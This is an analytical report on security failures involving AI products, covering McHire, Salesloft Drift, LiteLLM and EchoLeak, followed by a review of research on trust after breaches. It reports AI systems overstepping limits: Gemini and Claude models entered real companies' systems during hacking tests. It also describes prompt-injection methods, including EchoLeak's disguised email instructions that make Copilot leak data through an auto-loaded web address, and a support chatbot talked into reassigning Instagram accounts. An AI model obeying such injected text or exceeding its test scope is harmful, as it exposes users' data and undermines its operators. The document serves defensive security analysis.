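McHire is a recruitment website that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use, according to *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, a report by security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry on ian.sh. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. In mid-2025, Carroll and Curry spent a few hours looking for flaws after seeing Reddit complaints about the bot's nonsensical answers. They tried a prompt injection, but Olivia seemed able to give only preset replies. They then got into the staff area by entering "123456" as both username and password.

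This login gave the researchers very little by itself, because it belonged to a test account for a test restaurant whose listed employees all worked for Paradox.ai. But the site also didn't check whether an account had the right to see a particular applicant's record. The researchers could therefore retrieve applicants' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, as well as tokens for logging in as the applicants.

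The flaw was serious mainly because one system held the chats of everyone who had ever applied through McHire, in records numbered up to about 64 million. Weak controls had also persisted for years. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019 and that the company's penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, had missed the flaw in access to records.

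Paradox.ai said the problem was limited to one client, but Krebs on Security (2025) found poor passwords elsewhere in the company. Malware on a developer's personal device had exposed hundreds of passwords, most of them weak or reused. The developer had once used the same seven-digit password for several large clients' accounts. Paradox.ai replied that few of the exposed passwords still worked.

The confirmed harm was tiny compared with the number of records within reach. Carroll and Curry downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained personal information. Paradox.ai says that most of the records in the system contained no personal information. If so, fewer than about 32 million did, half the number in the headlines. The company also says that only the two researchers used the test account. This is reassuring about the password, but less so about the other flaw, which anyone with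 an ordinary McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited.

Paradox.ai had published no security contact, so the researchers had difficulty finding someone to tell. They reported the flaws at 5:46 p.m. on 30 June 2025, and the password stopped working within two hours. Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both problems.

A dishonest restaurant manager could have read other restaurants' applications even without the weak password, so the password increased the number of possible attackers but not the number of records each could reach. If the system had properly checked access to records, an intruder who guessed the password would have seen only the test restaurant. The same two flaws would have exposed far fewer people if Paradox.ai had deleted old applications or kept each franchisee's applicants in a separate system. Less sensitive data would also have reduced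 the harm, although the lack of Social Security numbers already limited the scope for identity theft.

### Stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies can connect it to other systems, such as Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. These connections use OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from Drift's customers.

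The initial flaw is unknown. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, investigators from the security company Mandiant found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June, and later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that Salesloft had not explained how they got into the account or the cloud environment. The case is therefore weak evidence that a small mistake can have large consequences, although it is a good example of how a breach at one supplier can reach many companies.

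Connectedness enlarged the breach most, because one supplier held access tokens for hundreds of companies' systems. Many of those tokens worked from any internet address, and some stayed active after they were no longer needed. The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for unrelated reasons, but kept its token active, planning to retire it by the end of August, while it made sure nothing still depended on it. The attackers used the token before Zscaler retired it.

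The stolen data was sensitive partly by accident. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts to between 8 and 18 August and say they believe the attackers mainly wanted passwords and keys to further systems. Companies don't normally store these in a customer database, but customers who need technical help sometimes paste them into a support request.

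Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reports that the attackers entered its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched the same text, found 104 of its own access tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

The total number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while CyberScoop reported that nearly 40 companies have publicly said the attack affected them. The larger number includes at least one company that the attackers targeted without success, the identity-management firm Okta, so it isn't a count of thefts. The smaller number excludes victims that haven't disclosed the attack.

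Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. The revocation closed hundreds of connections at once, but it came two days after the last known theft from Salesforce and three days after Cloudflare lost its data. Google later found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Customers who managed their own keys had to revoke them individually.

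Okta's experience gives some idea of how stronger controls would have helped. Okta reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system and failed because the system accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Zscaler, which faced the same attackers in the same month, lost customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Revoking its token in July would also have prevented this loss. The harm also depended on how much Drift could access. Elastic, another software company, found that Drift had exposed one email account to the attackers but that its Salesforce data was safe.

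These comparisons are more informative than a single company's guess about what would have saved it, but they have limits. Okta sells identity security, and setting up the restriction took considerable work. Its security chief told CyberScoop that the attackers seemed to have run one automated script against every target and had not persisted. They had already been inside Drift's cloud environment, and with more determination they might have found a way to connect from an approved address. Okta reports in *First Drift, now Gainsight* that it also escaped a similar theft of tokens from another supplier that autumn, which makes luck a slightly less likely explanation.

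This was mainly a common-cause failure, because the attack did not spread from one Drift customer to another. It could have become a cascade if the stolen keys had given access to further systems. Cloudflare may have seen an attempt at this. On 9 August, before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the attackers tested a Cloudflare customer's token they had obtained elsewhere, possibly from another Drift customer, but the token was invalid.

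### A tampered update to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use language models from many developers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python components. Both contained code that searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to the attackers.

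In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that checked LiteLLM's code for vulnerabilities each time the company prepared a release. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM had not "pinned" it to a particular version, so a tampered copy ran as part of the normal process.

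Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* quotes researchers who trace the attack back to 28 February, when an automated bot stole an access token from the Trivy project. Trivy's maker, Aqua, repaired the visible damage but left some of the access open. The researchers say the group behind the campaign used the credentials from each break-in to reach its next target. The incomplete repair at the beginning allowed this cascade to continue.

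Two further conditions at LiteLLM let the tampered scanner do more harm. The scanner ran in the same environment as every other release step, and the keys for publishing new versions were permanently stored there. A tool that only needed to read code could therefore also read the keys. Perrow's warning about safeguards applies here, since LiteLLM had added the scanner to make its software safer, and it gave attackers a way in.

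LiteLLM's popularity then exposed many other organisations. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports about 3.4 million downloads a day. Some users may not have known they had LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it automatically.

The number of organisations that lost anything is harder to determine. LiteLLM says the tampered versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Red Sky Alliance says about three hours. At LiteLLM's average download rate, there would have been about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours. Both figures probably overstate the number of infections, because many downloads would have been of older versions and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

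A later estimate is hard to check. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, reports more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 software pipelines (automated systems for building and testing programs). It does not distinguish between pipelines that ran the malicious code and those from which attackers received working keys. The firmly established facts are that attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials and used them to distribute code designed to steal more credentials.

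PyPI contained the attack by blocking the two versions. LiteLLM replaced its keys, checked its previous 20 versions and paused releases until 30 March. None of this could recover keys already taken from users' computers, so each affected organisation had to find and replace its own.

As in the Drift case, some users had a control that others lacked. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that customers who ran its official packaged version escaped because it specified exactly which component versions to install. Anyone who didn't upgrade that day also escaped. But pinning versions in this way also delays security fixes, and the scans of Ollama servers showed how long old flaws can persist. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions of its components. If its own users had waited a day before upgrading, they would have avoided the attack by either estimate of its duration, provided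 that someone else noticed the tampering in the meantime.

Removing any one of several conditions inside LiteLLM would probably have protected all its users. For example, the company could have pinned a clean version of Trivy so that the tampered scanner never ran, or kept the publishing keys out of the scanner's environment so that it couldn't find them. The harm in the final step also depended on the library's popularity. A library with 3,400 downloads a day would have had only about 94 in the same 40 minutes, and the attackers might not have considered it worth attacking.

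### Autumn 2026

The most damaging incidents reported in autumn 2026 mostly involve AI as the attacker's tool, not as the target. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, describes one operator who used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. The confirmed theft is much larger than the seven records in the McHire case, but the incident doesn't show what made an AI system easier or more harmful to attack.

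Spain's data protection authority also announced the first breach reported to it that was attributed to an autonomous AI agent, which changed personal data and accessed invoices. In Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026), the authority cautions that its information comes from the affected organisation and that one notification can't establish a trend. In a blog post that ITPro's *Spain says it has seen first AI agent hack* quotes in translation, the authority adds that AI creates no new threats but makes existing techniques faster, more adaptable and usable on a larger scale. If so, the number of attempts in the loss formula may rise even for organisations whose systems have not changed.

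AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three real companies' systems in May during a test of its hacking ability. The evaluators had given a fictional target a domain name that matched a real company's, and a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The choice of name would have been harmless in an isolated environment. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic had already disclosed that its Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests because of a similar error.

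However, nobody attacked Gemini or Claude. The open connection caused harm without an outside threat, so these cases are accidents rather than examples of threat exacerbators, at least from the developers' perspective. For the affected companies, the models were the threat, and weak passwords or published credentials were the vulnerabilities.

In 2026, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to attach a new email address to each account (Willison, 2026). Willison doubts that this counts as a prompt injection, because the hackers made an ordinary request and the bot had permission to carry it out. The same request would have done no harm if the bot had only been able to explain how account recovery works. The number of accounts lost is unclear, which makes the case less useful for judging severity.

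### EchoLeak: sensitive data and no known theft

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a person's work email, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary text. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an unrelated question, it could include internal information in a web address. The employee's browser would load the address without a click, sending the information to the attacker.

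Copilot had all three elements of Willison's "lethal trifecta", and Microsoft's filters failed to recognise the disguised instructions. The flaw could have affected organisations around the world because they used the same service. Microsoft rated it critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10.

No confirmed harm followed. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, and it became public in June. Microsoft said that it had no evidence of real attacks and that no customers were affected. This doesn't completely rule out a theft, especially since one would have looked much like a browser loading an image. In the Drift case, by contrast, companies found records of the attackers copying their data.

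If criminals had discovered EchoLeak first, each successful attack could have exposed whatever Copilot could retrieve for the targeted employee. The malicious email could have distorted an answer but revealed little if Copilot had lacked access to internal data. If there had been no way to send data out automatically, the attacker would have needed the employee's help to extract it. Microsoft's filters would have kept the instructions from reaching the model if they had worked.

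Because every Copilot customer used a service on Microsoft's own servers, one technique might have worked against all of them, but Microsoft could also protect all of them with one repair, which it took about four months to make. LiteLLM's users, by contrast, had to check their own computers and replace their own keys. A shared component can therefore increase the damage from an attack while shortening the time a known flaw remains open. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the supplier acts.

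### How the cases compare

The table separates what attackers could have reached from what somebody is known to have taken.

| | McHire | Salesloft Drift | LiteLLM | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 64 million chat records | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | About 3.4 million downloads a day | Organisations using Copilot |
| Data sensitivity | Contact details and job applications | Customer records, including some passwords and keys | Passwords and keys | Work email, documents and chats |
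| Weak controls | Trivial password; no check on access to records | Tokens that worked from any address at many companies | Publishing keys within reach of a scanner; unpinned components | Filters that missed disguised instructions |
| Connectedness | Many restaurants in one system | One supplier linked to hundreds of companies | Trivy to LiteLLM to LiteLLM's users | Outside email and internal data in one assistant |
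| Within reach | Up to 64 million records, fewer than half with personal data | Data that customers had connected to Drift | Keys on computers that installed the tampered versions | Whatever Copilot could retrieve for a user |
| Known to be taken | Seven records, by researchers | Data from Cloudflare, Zscaler and others | LiteLLM's publishing keys; no reliable total for its users | None |

McHire has the largest number in the table but the smallest confirmed loss other than EchoLeak. Headlines counted the records that could be accessed, which readers could easily have mistaken for stolen records. The distinction matters for the loss formula because the number of accessible records indicates the possible loss, while the actual loss depends on how many were taken.

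In both the Drift and LiteLLM cases, the attackers went after keys. A stolen phone number mainly harms its owner, but a stolen key can open another system with millions of records, so a key's sensitivity depends on what it gives access to. Unlike personal data, keys can be cancelled by their owner. A hospital that discovers a stolen token within an hour may prevent most of the harm by revoking it, but it can't undo the exposure of a patient's diagnosis. Logging and quick revocation therefore probably protect keys better than they protect medical records.

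Weak controls appear in every column, but they combined in different ways. In the LiteLLM case, the attack needed several weaknesses together to reach users, so fixing any one could have stopped it. In the McHire case, fixing the password would have left the other flaw exploitable by thousands of restaurant staff. An organisation that counts its missing controls without checking how they depend on one another could easily fix the less important one.

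### Why cases can't show how often this happens

A single case is enough to prove that a pathway exists. The LiteLLM case, for example, showed that a compromised security scanner is a real danger to AI software. But cases can't show how often a pathway leads to serious harm, because the public hears about large failures much more often than about small ones.

Suppose 10,000 organisations each have a flaw like McHire's password, and 1% of the flaws lead to a large loss. If the public learns about 80% of the large losses but only 1% of the flaws that do little harm, it will hear of 80 large losses and 99 flaws that did little harm. Someone who studied the published cases would conclude that about 45% of such flaws lead to a large loss, when the true figure is 1%.

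The cases here became public for reasons mostly unrelated to how typical they are. Carroll and Curry examined McHire because of complaints on Reddit. According to CyberScoop, more than 20 of the nearly 40 companies that disclosed being affected by the Drift attack sell cybersecurity products. These companies may have been unusually attractive targets, but they also have more staff who can detect a theft and stronger reasons to explain it publicly.

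Even failures inside large AI companies may stay private unless someone tells a journalist. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes how an engineer at Meta followed an agent's faulty advice and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues for more than two hours. There was no attacker. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story, and Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. It is impossible to know how many similar mistakes companies have corrected without publicity.

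In Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, experts list controls that McHire lacked, including reviews of dormant accounts, regular password changes and multifactor authentication. Most of these would probably have helped, but finding a gap at a breached company is weak evidence that the gap caused the breach, because an expert can find one after any breach. If an organisation has a 20% chance of lacking each of 20 recommended controls, and the gaps are independent, it has a 99% chance of lacking at least one.

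Customers who relied on security audits and questionnaires would have had little reason to single out Paradox.ai or Drift as a risk beforehand. Paradox.ai announced in 2019 that it had passed audits against two demanding security standards, according to Krebs on Security, although the company says it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time. Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that Drift had passed his company's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others.

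Investigators could learn much more by comparing all the organisations that faced the same attack. Okta and Zscaler are two of the 700 or more that Drift's attackers may have targeted. If Salesforce published anonymous figures on how many of these organisations restricted internet addresses, and how many with and without the restriction lost data, researchers could estimate how much it helped against those attackers. PyPI's download records could help show how many LiteLLM users avoided the tampered versions by pinning. Neither comparison would show how often suppliers lose their keys.

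## Evidence on loss of trust after security failures

In experiments, people judge other AI systems by one system's failure, but hardly any research covers trust after real attacks on AI. After ordinary data breaches, customers usually react for weeks or months and then return to their old habits. This evidence is too weak to support the popular claim that a small flaw in a single AI product can lead to a general loss of trust in AI.

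The claim that security failures reduce trust covers several kinds of trust. If an attacker stole patient records through a hospital's AI assistant, doctors might stop trusting the assistant, the hospital might stop trusting its supplier, and patients might stop trusting medical AI in general. Any of these could happen without the others. What people say can also differ from what they do. For example, a doctor who says they distrust the assistant may have to keep using it.

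### Why trust may fall faster than it rises

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. An accident is more visible than a year without one, and people give it more weight. They also tend to find bad news more credible than good news. Distrust then persists because people avoid the contact that might change their minds. Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food for *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004) and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones did.

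This asymmetry can be rational, so a sharp fall in trust is not in itself a sign of panic. Suppose half of all suppliers are careful, with a 1% chance of a breach each year, and half are careless, with a 10% chance. A breach raises the probability that a supplier is careless from 50% to 91%. A year without a breach lowers it only from 50% to 48%, so it takes about 24 such years to cancel out one breach.

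Existing trust can limit how much trust an industry loses after bad news. Two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), found evidence that people's reactions to news depended on how much they already trusted the industry, as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Such surveys measure what people say about news, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it changes people's behaviour.

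### Reliance after a visible mistake

Experiments on automated advice come closer to measuring behaviour. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

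Later studies found that this reaction depends on what people believe about the algorithm. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithms partly because they assumed algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm can learn reduced the aversion. A supplier might regain trust in the same way by explaining how it fixed a flaw. But the explanation could restore more trust than the fix justifies, especially for prompt injection, where blocking one attack may not stop the next.

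However, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites research in which people reacted less negatively to a company's scandal when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. Other studies it cites found that people felt less moral outrage at discrimination by an algorithm.

People also reject good advice when there has been no security failure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI decision aid. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, members of the US public rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and participants from the West Point military academy about 44%. Researchers who measure reliance only after a breach could easily mistake this ordinary reluctance for an effect of the breach.

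How much trust people lose also depends on the kind of mistake. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people infer too much from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy. Prompt injection may provoke this error, because few doctors would email patient records to a stranger on a web page's instructions. Someone who heard that an assistant had done so might conclude, without good reason, that it was also bad at checking drug doses.

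### What customers do after a breach

Many customers say they would leave a business that had a data breach. SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches Can Lead to Customer Drop-Off, Survey Finds* reports on a survey of data breach victims. A third said they would shop elsewhere if their preferred retailer had a breach, and 30% of patients said they would change healthcare provider.

Records of actual behaviour show smaller and shorter effects. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) compared digital payments with cash payments on an Indian food delivery platform. *When the Data Are Out* (Turjeman and Feinberg, 2024) studied a dating site for people seeking affairs, where exposure could be very damaging. *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* (Molitor) examined a breach of more than 380 million hospitality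 customer records. *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* (Sabherwal, 2026) compared Facebook users whose data had reached the consultancy Cambridge Analytica with users whose data had not.

| Study | First reaction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Digital payments fell 9% relative to cash | Gone three months later |
| Turjeman and Feinberg | Less searching and messaging, more deleted photos | Signs of normal use by the third week |
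| Molitor | Revenue fell | About two months |
| Sabherwal | Victims' trust fell more than other users' | Difference largely gone within six months |

The Facebook comparison could miss a general loss of trust, which is what the popular claim predicts. If the scandal lowered everyone's trust equally, victims and other users would have the same attitudes, and the study would find no lasting difference. Sabherwal also warns that people who stay have not necessarily regained their confidence. Leaving Facebook means losing contact with friends, so many users have little choice. A hospital that has built its routines around one assistant may find it similarly hard to leave.

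Customers can also protect themselves without leaving, and a company that counts only departures would miss this caution. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, found that a retailer's affected customers spent less after a breach and shifted to sales channels that the breach hadn't affected. The most loyal customers reacted least. The Philadelphia Fed's *How Data Breaches Affect Consumer Credit* (2017) reports that some people exposed to a breach froze access to their credit reports but kept the same lenders and went on using their credit cards.

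Even stated trust may barely change after a breach. *Wait, Is This Dangerous For Me?* (Schlackl and Pethig, 2024) reports a pilot experiment with 95 Americans, some of whom were told that their own mobile phone provider had suffered a breach. Their average trust was 4.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 among people who had read no such news. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 30 people in each group, the true drop could plausibly be as large as 0.8 points.

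### What investors do after a breach

Researchers use event studies to measure how investors react to a security failure. They use the movement of the wider market to predict how the company's share price would have changed without the failure, and call the difference between the actual and predicted change the abnormal return.

*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks on US companies between 2005 and 2017. The companies' average abnormal stock return was −0.8% over three days. It was −1.1% when attackers took financial information, such as card numbers, and −0.2% when they didn't, although this difference could be due to chance. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 later incidents and estimated that companies lost an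 average of $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days.

These averages may be less certain than they look. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, found an average fall of about 0.9% for incidents between 2012 and 2022, but this was not statistically significant after allowing for the extra volatility that incidents cause and the tendency of affected companies' shares to move together. The paper still found losses of 1.3% for data breaches and 5.2% for the health sector. This fits the idea that sensitive data makes an attack more harmful, but the paper compared many types of incident and company, and a few such comparisons can look significant by chance.

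The effect may be larger in more recent filings. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) used 54 reports that companies had to file with the US financial regulator and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.1% from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Small companies lost 7.5%, while larger ones gained 0.4%. However, Block didn't subtract the movement of the wider market. The study also sorted companies by their current size, so a company whose shares had collapsed since its breach was more likely to count as small.

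Evidence on longer periods conflicts. Schlackl and Pethig's review concludes that breaches have little or no effect on annual returns and sales, whereas Maréchal and colleagues cite a study that found a 3.5% loss over a year.

A fall in share price measures loss of trust only indirectly, because it also reflects the legal bills and repair costs that investors expect. Kamiya and colleagues tried to separate these costs from loss of trust for 75 attacks, and attributed about 99% of a $104 billion loss to something other than direct costs. But they included only attacks followed by a fall in the share price. Share prices also move for unrelated reasons, so excluding the rises probably exaggerated the loss. Their finding that sales growth slowed by about three percentage points is better evidence that some customers reacted.

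### Spillover to other companies and other AI systems

When one company is attacked, investors also mark down the shares of companies that were not. Kamiya and colleagues found that the shares of other companies in the same industry fell by 0.37% over three days, a little under half the fall for the attacked companies. Kashmiri, Nicol and Hsu (2017) found that a large breach at the retailer Target lowered the share prices of other US retailers, and that the effect depended partly on how similar their size and products were to Target's.

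A company can also gain from a competitor's trouble. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) discusses how bad news from the chipmaker Intel could raise the share price of its competitor AMD. If an AI supplier had a breach, investors might expect customers to move to its rivals, or might fear that the rivals had the same flaw. The first effect would raise a rival's share price and the second would lower it, so the price could change little even if both effects were large.

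Experiments suggest that when one AI system fails, people readily expect others to fail too. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services such as disability benefits. Participants generalised more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's mistake to other people. The researchers think this is because people see AI systems as more alike than humans are.

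*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports the experiments closest to a security incident. In the first, participants read about an AI or human assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. Those who read about the AI then rated how likely chatbot assistants in general were to behave immorally. Their average rating was 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.74 among participants who read about harmless software. Ratings of human assistants rose by a similar amount when the assistant was human. In a second experiment, where the assistant had a name, its behaviour worsened opinions of its whole group (AIs or humans in general) only when the assistant was an AI.

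These results concern moral judgements of a fictional AI that caused harm on purpose. After a prompt injection, people could blame the attacker or the supplier instead. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 real AI incidents, but it examines how companies respond to them in their filings rather than how trust changes. No published study appears to have measured trust in a product, its supplier and AI in general both before and after a real attack on an AI system. The claim that such attacks cause a lasting, general loss of trust is therefore an inference, and the breach studies are mostly evidence against a lasting loss.

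Some spillover of distrust to other products would be justified. If an attack exploits a weakness in a model that ten products use, customers of all ten have reason to worry. The thefts through Drift relied on stolen access tokens, so they gave customers good reason to check suppliers' tokens but little reason to distrust language models.

### Too much trust

Excessive trust is a threat exacerbator. An organisation that believes its assistant is safe may give it wider permissions, which makes attacks more harmful, and check its actions less often, which makes attacks more likely to succeed. Like high autonomy, excessive trust also contributes to accidents that involve no attacker.

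Greater trust in a model can outweigh an improvement in its security. Suppose 1% of injected instructions make a hospital's AI assistant propose a harmful action, and reviewers catch 90% of those proposals, so 0.1% of the attacks succeed. A new model reduces the 1% to 0.2%, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 30% of its harmful proposals. The attack success rate rises to 0.14%, although the model is five times as resistant. If the hospital also grants the new model permissions that double the loss from each successful attack, the expected loss per attempted attack is 2.8 times what it was.

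These numbers are invented, but people do over-trust automated advice. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes research in which people believed algorithms performed almost perfectly, and notes that people may defer to an algorithm even when they know better. The same people may lose trust quickly after an error, so excessive trust before an incident could make the later loss of trust sharper. Trusting a system plausibly leads people to grant it wide permissions, but that needs to be tested separately.

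Buyers often have little basis for their trust. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations use AI in their main business. Ten described having to rely on "blind faith" that other companies comply with the rules, and 13 said organisations were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. Two said that auditors face financial pressure to approve what they inspect. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the interviews identify shared concerns but don't measure how common they are across the industry.

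The interviews were about judging AI systems in general, so they offer only indirect evidence of what buyers would need after a breach. Ten participants wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and eight complained about a lack of tools for assessing AI. Three wanted real-time technical assessments, and two wanted certificates backed by measurements. After a breach, a buyer with these concerns would probably want to know who was responsible and to see test results for the repair, which a reassuring letter or another questionnaire would not provide.

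Suppliers can't simply rely on users to be sceptical. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Google argued that users already knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. A German court rejected this defence, finding that nothing in the content warned the reader it might be unreliable.

### Harm or correction

A fall in trust is a correction if people previously thought a system was safer than it was. Kamiya and colleagues use a model in which investors and customers already know a company's true risk. In this model, a successful attack usually doesn't damage the company's reputation, because nobody learns anything new from it. If a company's reputation does fall after an actual attack, this suggests that people either had underestimated the risk or are now overestimating it.

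Some of the share-price evidence fits the first explanation. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that share prices fell more for first-time victims and for companies with stronger privacy systems, where a breach would be more surprising. But they interpret the larger falls for first-time victims as partly an overreaction, and the size of a fall alone can't establish whether investors overreacted. A fall that later reversed without any improvement in security would be better evidence of overreaction.

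Corrections can also make systems safer. Kamiya and colleagues found that in the three years after an attack that exposed financial information, companies' boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk across the whole company, relative to similar companies that had not been attacked. But suppliers have less reason to improve if customers soon return or could never leave. Sabherwal concludes that regulation may be needed because customers' reactions fade quickly.

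Loss of trust becomes harmful when it goes beyond the evidence or spreads to systems unrelated to the failure. Longoni and colleagues warn that people who hear about one faulty government algorithm may become less willing to apply for public services. Someone who gives up a benefit because an unrelated system failed loses money without being any safer.

A justified fall in trust should count as a correction, even when it costs the supplier money. If a hospital replaces a careless supplier with a safer one, the first supplier's lost revenue is not a loss to society, although the cost of switching is. An analyst estimating the severity of an attack should therefore include switching costs and the value of any safe services that people stop using, but should not count every lost customer as harm.
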